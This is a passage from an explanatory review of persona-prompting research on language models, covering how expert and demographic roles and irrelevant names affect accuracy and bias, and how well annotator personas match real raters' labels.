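$\tau$ is 1 when the order is exactly as expected and −1 when it is completely reversed. Suppose the six education personas, from uneducated to graduate level, score 60, 62, 61, 65, 68 and 67. Two of the 15 pairs are reversed (primary and middle school, college and graduate), so $\tau = (13 - 2)/15 = 0.73$.

Kendall's correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so scores that rose only from 60.0 to 60.5 in the expected order would also get a perfect 1. Field and specialization have only three levels each, so three scores in random order would match the expected order one time in six. To guard against such chance results, the researchers resampled the model's responses 10,000 times and counted a correlation only if its 95% interval excluded zero.

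### What the nine models did

Expert roles met their requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. On most of these tasks, the role made no significant difference. Counting that as success is generous for the smaller tasks, because a loss of a few points on 200 logic puzzles could easily go undetected. Llama 3.1 70B did best. None of its question-specific experts significantly lowered accuracy on any task, and those at the middle level of specialization raised it on 37%. But with Gemma 2 27B, the most specialized experts lowered accuracy on 22% of tasks and raised it on only 11%.

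Irrelevant details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. The share was lowest for colours in Qwen2.5 3B and highest for colours in Llama 3.1 70B and names in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Bigger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

On 3% to 14% of tasks, Robustness was significantly positive, which means the model scored lower with no persona than with any of the names or colours. The content of the names seems unlikely to explain this. The extra sentence itself may have helped, perhaps by changing the format of the model's answers, which a program extracted by searching for set patterns. The experiment had no control personas like the "helpful assistant" paraphrases of Luz de Araujo and Roth, so it can't fully separate the effect of a name from the effect of adding a sentence.

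### Why the worst case looks worse than the average

The worst effect across names shows harm that can cancel out in an average. If six names each raise accuracy by 3 points and six each lower it by 3, the average effect is zero but the worst is −3 points.

The lowest result also partly reflects bad luck, just as the best of several prompts partly reflects good luck. If names shifted accuracy at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the largest drop among the twelve would typically be about 1.6 points. For six colours, it would be about 1.3 points.

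Significance tests have the same problem. At the usual 0.05 threshold, a harmless persona has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop. If the personas were independent, at least one of six colours would show such a drop on 14% of tasks, and at least one of twelve names on 26%. These figures are rough because the personas share a baseline and so aren't fully independent. Still, the 14% for colours in Qwen2.5 3B could be mostly chance, while the 59% in the Llama models is far too high for that. A regression that estimated one effect for each type of persona also found significant drops for names and colours, which suggests that the harm doesn't come only from picking the worst persona.

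Which measure is more useful depends on the decision. A company that names its assistant gives every customer the same name, so it has good reason to check how much an unlucky choice could lower performance. The average is a better guide to how much adding a name usually lowers performance.

### Education, field and specialization

The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order of education on 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller ones, and all the Qwen models, mostly showed no significant correlation. Results for field and specialization were also mostly not significant. When the researchers pooled all the models and tasks, each attribute had a significant but small effect. The last column below multiplies the gain per level by the number of steps:

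| Attribute | Gain per level | Levels | Implied gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.7 points | 6 | 3.5 points |
| Match between the expert's field and the task | 0.2 points | 3 | 0.4 points |
| Specialization | 0.8 points | 3 | 1.6 points |

The 0.4-point gap for field is the same size as the gap Zheng and colleagues found between roles from the right and wrong fields. Education has the widest gap, though the upward trend didn't continue with the graduate-level persona.

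Some of the gain from specialization may come from hints in the role. Gemma had read each question before it wrote the expert role, and the examples it imitated could be very specific. The example for a question about a remainder after division by 7 was an expert in modular arithmetic. In another example, the task was to answer from a passage that contradicts well-known facts. The most specialized expert for that task was good at using such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is more or less an instruction for doing the task. Across all models and tasks, the two more specialized kinds of expert produced significant gains, while the broad and hand-written experts did not.

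### Three attempts at a fix

The researchers tried three ways to make models use a role properly:

- **Instruction** adds rules to the prompt. The model should use the persona's specialized knowledge, match its level of knowledge, and not let irrelevant attributes affect the answer.
- **Refine** has the model answer with no persona first. A second prompt then shows it that answer and asks it to revise the answer in the role.
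- **Refine + Instruction** uses the same two steps and adds the rules to the second.

In the smaller models, these methods increased the number of tasks on which expert roles and irrelevant details lowered accuracy. They helped only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, where names and colours lowered accuracy less and expert roles kept their advantage.

A likely reason is that the methods require more ability. To follow the rules, a model has to work out which parts of a role matter for the question. To revise well, it has to recognize a correct answer and leave it alone, and a weaker model may replace it with a wrong one. *Principled Personas* did not test this explanation. The threshold of 70 billion parameters is approximate, since the study included only two models that large and none between 27 and 70 billion.

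None of the methods consistently improved Fidelity, and the two that used revision often reduced it, even in the largest models. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the second answer stays close to the first. Anchoring limits the damage from an irrelevant name, but it also makes a model less likely to give the wrong answers expected of an uneducated persona. That would suit a developer who wants a correct answer in a particular tone, but not one who wants to simulate people. If only accuracy matters, leaving out the role avoids the problem without a second request.

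### Demographic roles in 2023

In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues tested 19 demographic roles on 24 datasets, mostly MMLU subjects, using mainly the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They compared each role with "a human", which scored about the same as no persona. They averaged every result over three wordings of the persona instruction and three runs of each.

In 80% of the roles, GPT-3.5 did significantly worse than as "a human" on at least one of the 24 datasets. That threshold is low, but some roles had much larger effects. In relative terms, the model's accuracy fell by more than 35% on average as "a physically-disabled person" or "a religious person", and by 69% on college chemistry in the religious role.

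Refusals accounted for 58% of the errors in the disabled role, but less than 11% in roles based on race, gender or politics. GPT-3.5 would write that, as a physically disabled person, it could not do mathematical calculations. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. Accuracy still differed between roles on questions that the model answered in both. On college mathematics, its accuracy was 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, but that dataset has only 99 questions and this analysis used a single run.

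The wording of the roles probably contributed. One version told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". This wording encourages the model to estimate how much chemistry a religious person knows, even though religious people include both chemists and people who never studied it. One of the three wordings produced much larger losses than the average of all three (53% compared with 40% for the disabled role).

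Gupta and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding instructions. Telling GPT-3.5 not to refuse, not to stereotype, or to assume the role was as competent as any human had little or no effect. The last instruction even widened the gap between the atheist and religious roles. Adding a relevant profession, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, did help, but this is only practical when the developer knows the subject in advance.

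The problem varied between models. In a smaller test with 12 roles, GPT-4 Turbo did significantly worse with five of them than with the role "a human", and Llama 2 70B did significantly worse with ten. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse with all 12, so an update had made that model more biased on this measure.

### Later tests of demographic roles

Later work has repeated parts of this experiment on newer models. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave four models roles such as "You are a female" and "You are a migrant" and asked them 100 questions from each of 18 MMLU subjects. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between roles showed a statistically significant difference, and only 2 did after correction for multiple tests.

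This is evidence against a general collapse, but it isn't a close replication. The models could reply only with a letter, which left no room for reasoning or an explained refusal. The roles did not include disability or religion, which had produced the widest gaps in 2023. With 100 questions, the exact McNemar test can't detect a gap smaller than 6 points.

The same study found clearer bias when the label described the user. Where grading differed significantly between men and women, the models were more likely to accept a woman's answer as correct, even if it was wrong. When users asked what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference, and the models often suggested lower salaries for women than for men.

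*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) reused the instruction to mirror a persona's "knowledge and abilities", this time on graduate-level science questions. In GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring gender or race was 2.2 to 5.7 percentage points. Assigning a gender changed DeepSeek-V3's score much more than the choice of gender did. Its scores in the gender roles were on average 18 points away from its score with no persona, while the highest and lowest of them were only 4.4 points apart.

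Larger differences appeared when models had to act over many steps. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested three models on household tasks, online shopping, operating-system commands, database queries and a card game. Scores on the operating-system and database tasks usually moved by 5 points or less, but the card game was much more volatile:

| Role | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 235B |
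|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Cao and colleagues interpret such shifts as signs of social stereotypes. The card game results give this little support, because the order of the roles differs so much between models. The White role was the best of the six in DeepSeek-V3 and the worst in Qwen3. Seventeen of the 18 scores are also below the baseline, which suggests that the way the roles were assigned may lower scores. The user assigned each role in a short opening exchange, in which the model agreed to help, and the baseline left out this exchange. A neutral role in the same format would have shown how much of the loss came from the exchange.

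The ranking of roles can change even within a single model. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature, on Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. The best and worst personas differed between a stable setup and an unstable one. Giving only the persona's name was generally the most stable wording, and two wordings from *Bias Runs Deep* were among the least stable. A low score for one demographic role in a single setup is therefore weak evidence that the model is biased against that group in particular.

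Details about the user can also affect purely technical work. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told models that they were assisting a developer of a certain nationality, gender and level of experience. Across 18 such descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on programming problems fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, but OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B improved with all 18, by 3.4% to 5.7%. Bias for or against particular groups can't easily explain a gain shared by every description, so most of it probably came from the presence of a description rather than its demographic content.

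## Do personas change labels on contested texts, and do the labels match the people described?

Personas change many labels on contested texts, but the new labels are usually only slightly closer to those of the people described, and sometimes further away. This is partly because the details in a typical profile, such as age and gender, explain little of the disagreement among real annotators.

### Texts with no single correct label

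Suppose a colleague emails, "I need the figures by noon." One reader finds it efficient and another finds it curt. They understand the words the same way but expect different things from a colleague, and no further fact about the email would show that one of them is wrong. Toxicity is hard to label for the same reason, since how demeaning a joke seems depends partly on who hears it. Irony does depend on a fact, what the writer meant, but readers usually can't check it, so they rely on their own sense of what a person would say seriously.

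Many researchers now keep every annotator's rating, along with what the annotators reported about themselves, instead of reducing the ratings to a majority label. This approach is called perspectivism. With this data, researchers can test whether a persona imitates a particular annotator by putting that person's details before the text, asking the model for a rating and comparing it with the person's own. A persona can also stand for a group, in which case the target is the full spread of the group's ratings. The profile may contain a single trait, such as "Muslim", or several, as in "a 25-year-old Caucasian male". *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) uses both kinds.

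### How much a profile could tell a model

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first measured how strongly annotators' details are related to their ratings, without using a language model. They used $R^2$, the share of variance in the ratings that these details explain. Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean.

Take an invented example in which ten people rate how offensive a comment is, from 1 to 5. Five non-parents answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and five parents answer 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The overall mean is 3 and the variance is 1.4. The non-parents average 2.8 and the parents 3.2. Someone who guesses 3 for everybody has a mean squared error of 1.4, and someone who guesses each group's average has one of 1.36. Knowing who is a parent therefore explains

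$$R^2 = \frac{1.40 - 1.36}{1.40} = 2.9\%$$

of the variance. In general, using a variable in this way multiplies the typical error by $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, which here lowers it from 1.18 points to 1.17. If the guess has to be a whole number, the best guess is 3 for both groups. A model that changed its label when told that the annotator was a parent would be exaggerating a real difference.

Hu and Collier ran regressions on ten datasets of this kind. They let each text have its own average rating, so that they would not credit the annotators' details with differences between the texts. This table shows five of the ten datasets, along with a survey question about the 2012 US presidential election:

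| What people rated or reported | Explained by personal details | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Irony of online replies | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of comments from several sites | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

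Personal details explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance in nine of the datasets, and 0.5% in the tenth. The 10.6% came from the dataset with the most detailed profiles, which covered politics, religion, media habits and whether the annotator considered toxic posts a problem. Even there, using the regression perfectly would reduce the typical error by only about 5%, compared with 47% for the vote.

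These percentages somewhat understate what a profile could add. A model already has the text, so the profile only needs to explain the disagreement that remains. In the dataset with the richest profiles, they explain about 14% of it. The regressions also gave each trait the same effect on every text. Other researchers have found larger effects when a text concerns the annotator's own group, for example when gay annotators rate homophobic posts. A good model could in principle learn such combinations of trait and text, so Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline.

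### What profiles added to the models' predictions

Hu and Collier then asked language models to predict 600 individual ratings from each of four datasets, with and without the annotator's profile. For three datasets, the table shows the average error in points on a five-point scale, where lower is better. Irony has a yes-or-no label, so its column shows F1, where higher is better:

| Model | Toxicity of tweets | Toxicity, several sites | Politeness | Irony (F1) |
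|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.52 → 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.07 → 1.14 | 0.59 → 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.70 → 0.91 | 1.51 → 1.01 | 1.42 → 1.10 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 1.33 → 1.22 | 1.70 → 1.45 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.49 → 0.56 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 0.90 → 0.88 | 1.09 → 0.90 | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 1.16 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.54 → 0.58 |

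On average, profiles reduced the error by 0.14, 0.22 and 0.05 points. But on the tweets and emails, almost all the improvement came from Llama 2 70B, a base model (one not trained to follow instructions). Without it, the average change would be −0.01 on the tweets and +0.01 on the emails. GPT-4, the best model overall, did slightly worse with profiles on all three rating tasks but better on irony.

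On the tweets, Llama 2 70B's ratings explained 17% of the variance without the annotators' profiles and 40% with them. The details in the profiles explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, too little to account for the improvement. The extra text probably changed how the model used the rating scale.

Something similar may have happened with the comments from several sites. Five of the six models made smaller errors with profiles, but the share of variance that their ratings explained fell by 1 point on average. This would happen if the profiles shifted all of a model's ratings in the same direction. If a model rates everything too harshly, anything that makes it milder will reduce its error, even if it still can't tell a strict annotator from a lenient one. Swapping profiles between annotators would test this explanation. Hu and Collier reordered and reworded the profiles, which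 made little difference, but did not swap them.

Profiles helped most when annotators disagreed often but only slightly, as in ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, where the right adjustment is often a single step. They helped less when annotators were split between the two ends of the scale, as in 0, 4, 4, 4 and 0. A profile would then have had to move the rating from one end to the other, and the models rarely adjusted that far.

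Models use profiles well when personal details are more predictive of people's answers. Hu and Collier chose 21 questions from the 2012 election survey and asked models to predict the answers of 600 respondents, using two levels of personal detail. The more variance the details explained in a regression, the more the models explained. The best model, Tulu 2 DPO 70B, explained 81% as much variance as the regression, even though only the regression was fitted to the respondents' answers. But when the details explained less than 10% of the variance, as in almost all the text datasets, the models often explained none. Much of the failure on contested texts therefore seems to come from the weak link between profiles and ratings rather than a general inability to use profiles.

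### Wording and irrelevant details

The earlier study *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models, now long out of date, on seven datasets of toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and political stance. In the most extreme case, adding profiles changed more than 80% of the labels. No text changed its label in all 17 models, so the changes depended heavily on the choice of model.

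For the two datasets that came with annotators' real profiles, adding the annotator's profile raised InstructGPT's accuracy at predicting individual ratings from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment. Changing the instruction had much larger effects. With the profile held constant, paraphrasing the instruction changed 10% of InstructGPT's toxicity labels, and removing it changed 40%. The same paraphrase changed 35% of the sentiment labels from Meta's OPT-IML.

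Beck and colleagues also reported gains of up to 8 points in accuracy against the majority label, but these gains are weak evidence that the personas' labels matched those of the people described. They compared a vote over five profiles with a single answer given without a profile, and voting over five slightly different prompts can correct errors whatever the prompts contain. In five of the seven datasets, the profiles belonged to annotators of a different dataset, and accuracy still rose on some of those five.

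Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used a better control, a "placebo" that listed a person's height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoy. On a five-point scale, real demographic profiles moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness. Placebos moved them by similar amounts, sometimes more.

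The researchers still distinguish demographic effects from placebo effects, because the size of the placebo effect didn't depend on which colour or star sign they chose, while some demographic effects had a pattern. For example, Claude's politeness ratings changed by 0.16 points when the persona was aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 when it was over 65. This suggests that Claude responded to the stated age, but not that its ratings came closer to those of older people. The team also ran each prompt only once, with the models' default random sampling, so every difference includes some noise.

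### Personality types

Three studies from 2025 went beyond the usual demographic profile. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) assigned language models personality types from the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types by four either-or traits, such as Thinking or Feeling. Its scientific validity is limited, as the researchers acknowledge, but it provides a ready-made set of personas that real people can also use to describe themselves.

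First, 293 students and university staff judged whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech. The five personality types that said yes most often all had the Feeling trait, with ESFP (extraverted, sensing, feeling, perceiving) highest at 67.5%. But ESFJ, another Feeling type, was among the three types below 50%. Each type had only about 18 people on average, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

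The researchers then gave each type's name and official description to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and asked the models to label three hate-speech datasets. On the largest, which has 20,620 tweets, all four models leaned further towards "yes" with Thinking personas than with Feeling ones. The people in the survey had shown the opposite tendency.

The models also exaggerated small differences between types. As an ESFP, Qwen2.5 7B favoured "yes" on every tweet in the large dataset. As an ENFP, which differs by one letter, it gave a different label to 63% of them, so it labelled only about 37% as hate speech. In the survey, people of these two types differed by less than 8 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the survey used only 20 tweets from that dataset, but sampling is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The exact wording of the descriptions might explain it,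 but the experiment didn't test reworded versions.

### Individual annotators and groups

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compared personas for individual annotators ("strong perspectivism") with personas for groups ("weak perspectivism"). The researchers used Llama 2 13B to relabel two datasets. Three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three people with Western backgrounds had labelled the first, a set of tweets about Brexit. Eight gender studies experts had labelled the second, a set of conversations in which users sometimes abuse a chatbot.

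They measured how much the annotators agreed with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results for the individual personas:

| Dataset | Human annotators | Personas, temperature 0 | Personas, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot abuse | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Labels from different personas were much more alike than labels from different people, except on the chatbot conversations at high temperature. The extra disagreement at high temperature is only randomness, and it doesn't make any persona more like the person it describes.

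Five of the eight chatbot profiles described a white woman from Britain and differed in little except an invented first name, so it would be reasonable for the model to produce identical labels for them. The real annotators also had similar backgrounds but disagreed more often.

Sarumi and colleagues next trained small classifiers to predict each annotator's labels. On the human labels for the Brexit tweets, a classifier given only the text had an F1 of 68.6, and adding the annotator's identity raised this to 77.6. On the labels from individual personas, the text-only classifier scored 72.2, and adding the persona's identity lowered this to 69.4. The personas apparently lacked the consistent habits that a classifier could learn from real annotators.

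On the same tweets, the labels from the "Male Muslim Migrant" persona most resembled those of two annotators from the Western group. This comparison is limited because the model may have been answering a different question from the annotators. The prompt asked whether each tweet expressed hate "towards Brexit", while the original task was to find hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration.

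### Training on annotators' own ratings

A model might fail to imitate annotators because it has never learned how their profiles relate to their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B (training it further on examples of the task). They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators and gave the model one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with the annotator's ID number; or the text with both.

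When the test used new texts but annotators the model had already seen, adding the profile improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the ID number improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the ID alone. When the annotators were also new to the model, neither the profile nor the ID helped noticeably. The ID had no information to offer about a new annotator, but the profile should have helped if the model had learned how people of a certain age or education tend to rate.

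Adding the profile improved predictions mostly for annotators whose combination of traits nobody else in the dataset shared. It did not consistently improve them for people with common profiles. The model had apparently used a unique profile as a substitute for an ID number. For instance, it learned how one Asian woman with a graduate degree rated tweets, but nothing that carried over to other Asian women with graduate degrees.

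For most of the tasks, the training data included only about 180 to 350 annotators, which may be too few to reveal weak group patterns. But the sentiment task had 1,036, and there was no useful transfer to new annotators there either. Orlikowski and colleagues also point to a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues with different results, where demographic details improved predictions and annotator IDs made them worse.

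### From a group to a person

These results illustrate the general objection that demographic personas treat a group's tendency as if it determined what each member thinks. Inferring an individual's view from a group's tendency is called the ecological fallacy. In the invented example, parents rate the comment as more offensive on average. But if we pick one parent and one non-parent at random, the parent gives the higher rating 48% of the time, the lower rating 32% and the same rating 20%. A persona that always made parents stricter would therefore often be wrong about individuals.

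Adding details to a profile can narrow it to one person without showing how that person judges emails. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available details on five tasks, with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with human ratings by weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and gives partial credit for near misses.

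Profiles helped more models on toxicity than on any other task. Four of the five models did best with one to three details about the annotator, and none did best with all eight. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in agreement, from 0.276 to 0.323, when the profile gave the annotator's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding the annotator's race lowered agreement for Llama 3.2 3B from 0.349 to 0.252.

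Luck in choosing the best combination explains part of this, since eight details form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one full set. It can't explain all of it, because luck would favour sets of four most, since there are 70 of them. For most models, using the full set also gave significantly lower agreement on toxicity than using no profile.

### When the group is the target

Defenders of demographic personas can reply that many users don't need to predict individuals. A moderator may want to know whether parents in general would find a rule too lax. If 200 parents and 200 non-parents rated the invented comment with the same spread as before, the 0.4-point gap between the groups would have a margin of error of only about 0.23. So a difference that is almost useless for predicting one person's rating can still be clear and worth knowing when comparing groups.

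Personas might also help find texts that people will disagree about. Beck and colleagues flagged a text as contested if a model labelled it differently under different profiles, then compared the flags with where people actually disagreed. The most consistent model, Flan-T5 11B, had an average F1 of 0.62, which they considered promising. That score is modest, because flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67 if people disagreed about half of them.

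Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested the reply directly by comparing models with groups instead of individuals. They used 23 open-weight models and ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness from 971 people. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings in the group named in the prompt.

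One of their examples is a profane Reddit comment about religious politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Llama 70B as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
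| Llama 70B as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.2 |

The men and women have the same mean, but the men chose middling ratings while the women were divided. A comparison of averages would miss this. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the probabilities of a rating of $k$ or lower for the model and the group, the similarity score is

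$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|.$$

The similarity score runs from 0, when the two sets of ratings fall entirely at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when their distributions are identical. The male profile raises the similarity to the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. The female profile raises the similarity to the women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67, because it produces nearly unanimous ratings even though the women were divided.

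Across all the texts, the models without a profile were already closest to white and college-educated annotators. In the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, average similarity was 0.047 higher for white annotators than for Black annotators, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability one step on the scale. In the base models, the gap was 0.089. Schäfer and colleagues had found the same tendency in GPT-4o and Claude, whose offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators' ratings.

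Averaged over all groups, adding a profile made little difference to how closely the instruction-tuned models' ratings matched people's, because it moved them closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. This happened especially for offensiveness, where combining two traits made the harm worse. Larger models had the same problem but base models did not, which suggests that instruction tuning may be a cause.

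Each text had only about six ratings, so the spread of a group's ratings on one text could come from just two or three people. To guard against this, Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the group comparisons with equal numbers of raters and checked whether a model's most probable rating was the group's most common one. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026), which combines answers from several prompts, also found that gaps between personas remained under every method. Someone who adds a profile so that a minority group's view of offensive posts will count may therefore get labels that match that group's less closely than the model's default labels do.

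## How is a persona description generated from example texts?

The annotator profiles in the studies above came from details that people had reported about themselves. When nobody has collected such details, a language model can write personas from example texts instead. Bui and colleagues do this in three steps. A sentence encoder turns each text into an embedding, the K-means algorithm groups similar embeddings, and a language model summarizes the texts in each group as one persona, written like a description of a person.

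### Grouping the texts

For AG News, Bui and colleagues drew 1,000 articles at random from the training set and asked for 100 personas, so each persona summarizes ten articles on average. Their encoder represents every article as 768 numbers. Two are enough to show how the grouping works (the headlines and numbers are invented):

| Headline | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A. Late homer sends series to game seven | (9, 1) |
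| B. Ace pitcher to miss playoff opener | (8, 2) |
| C. Closer saves third game in a row | (7, 1) |
| D. City approves bond for new ballpark | (5, 5) |
| E. Central bank holds interest rates | (2, 8) |
| F. Retailer's profits beat forecasts | (1, 9) |

The user first chooses the number of groups, K. The algorithm starts with K centres, often the positions of randomly chosen texts. It then assigns each text to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its texts, repeating both steps until no text changes group.

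Suppose K is 2 and the starting centres are headlines A and B. In the first round, the other five headlines are all closer to B than to A, so the second centre moves to their average, (4.6, 5). Headlines B and C are now closer to A and switch groups. The centres move to (8, 1.3) and (2.7, 7.3), no more headlines switch groups, and the algorithm stops. The three baseball headlines form one group, and the ballpark bond headline is in the other with the two finance headlines.

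Each step lowers the total squared distance between the texts and their centres, or leaves it unchanged:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, $C_k$ is the set of texts in group $k$ and $\mu_k$ is the centre of that group. Here the total ends at 20.0. If the starting centres had been B and F, the algorithm would have put the ballpark story with baseball and stopped at 20.5. Both groupings are stable, so the starting point alone can decide which persona covers the story. Trying several starting points and keeping the lowest total reduces this problem. The choice of K matters too. With three groups, the ballpark story could have a group, and therefore a persona, to itself.

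### Summarizing a group as a person

For AG News, the model is given a group of articles described as "news blurbs written by a reporter" and is asked to write a concise persona that reflects the reporter's focus, style and interests. The prompt includes one sample persona: "a sports reporter, specializing in baseball news, with a focus on" the Major League Baseball playoffs. It also supplies the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to complete the sentence.

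That sample probably serves as a template, in which a kind of reporter specializes in one thing and focuses on another. The only other AG News persona that Bui and colleagues print in their prompts, a technology reporter who specializes in hardware and software and focuses on the PC industry, has the same form. The model is instructed to include a style, but the sample does not have one, so a model that copies it closely will describe what the reporter covers but not how they write. The equivalent prompt for restaurant reviews has two samples, a food critic and a casual diner who writes "personal and informal reviews", and the second shows how to describe a style.

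Bui and colleagues tried other wordings for the prompt that generates articles, but they did not report trying other sample personas. Rerunning the summaries on the same groups with a different sample persona, such as a political columnist with a dry wit, would show how much of each persona comes from the articles.

### Sorting personas into four topics

Each generated article also needs a topic label to serve as labelled training data, and Bui and colleagues get this label from the persona. They give a model the finished description in a second prompt and ask it to choose between world news, sports news, business news and sci/tech news. The prompt includes one solved example, the technology reporter, with the answer "D". The model replies with a letter, and every article generated under that persona gets the corresponding label. This step doesn't use the original articles' labels. Reviews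 don't need it, because the prompt that generates them already specifies whether the reviewer liked the film or restaurant.

Labelling 5,000 articles this way takes only 100 decisions, so one wrong letter would mislabel about 50 articles, or 1% of the training data, if the system used every persona equally often. Mixed groups of headlines are the most likely source of errors, because the prompt has no option for a persona that covers two topics. For example, a model might summarize headlines D, E and F as a business reporter with an interest in public finance, and an article about a stadium generated under that persona would then count as business. The single solved example might also nudge doubtful cases towards "D". Bui and colleagues don't report how accurate the sorting was.

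### A group of texts is not a writer

The summarizing prompt describes all the articles in a group as the work of one reporter, but K-means groups them without knowing who wrote them. Ten journalists covering the same playoff series could be combined into one persona, and a journalist who covers both baseball and city politics could contribute to two. The groups are likely to follow subject matter because the encoder represents meaning more than style. Bui and colleagues accordingly define a persona on their project page as a group-level identity or pattern of behaviour.

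This may not matter for generating news articles on four topics, but it matters much more for simulating people, because the combination of baseball and city politics is part of what makes the second journalist an individual. *Synthia* (2025) stays closer to individuals by building personas from the posts of users on the social network Bluesky. It removes handles, email addresses and similar identifiers before a model writes the personas, and records how the personas are connected through the users' interactions. This approach requires texts with known authors, which Bui and colleagues assume they don't have.

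### Starting from a task

The simplest alternative needs no example texts by the people being described. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a task and asked it to describe the most suitable expert. The prompt contained three tasks with expert descriptions that the researchers had revised by hand. For "Describe the structure of an atom", the model wrote a paragraph about a physicist who can explain the nucleus, its protons and neutrons, and the electrons that orbit it in shells. GPT-3.5 then answered the question in that role.

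The description contains most of the answer, so it partly serves as a plan for that answer. GPT-4 preferred the expert's answer on 48.5% of 500 tasks and the ordinary answer on 23%. But the expert answers were 28% longer on average, at 138 words against 108, and GPT-4 may have favoured them for their length. A fixed instruction to answer as an expert in the field produced answers averaging 109 words.

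*Principled Personas* used a similar method to generate its question-specific experts. These personas describe what a task seems to require, but contain no information about how a real physicist, for example, writes or judges. Each task also produces one kind of expert, whereas a real population would give varied responses.

### Starting from web pages

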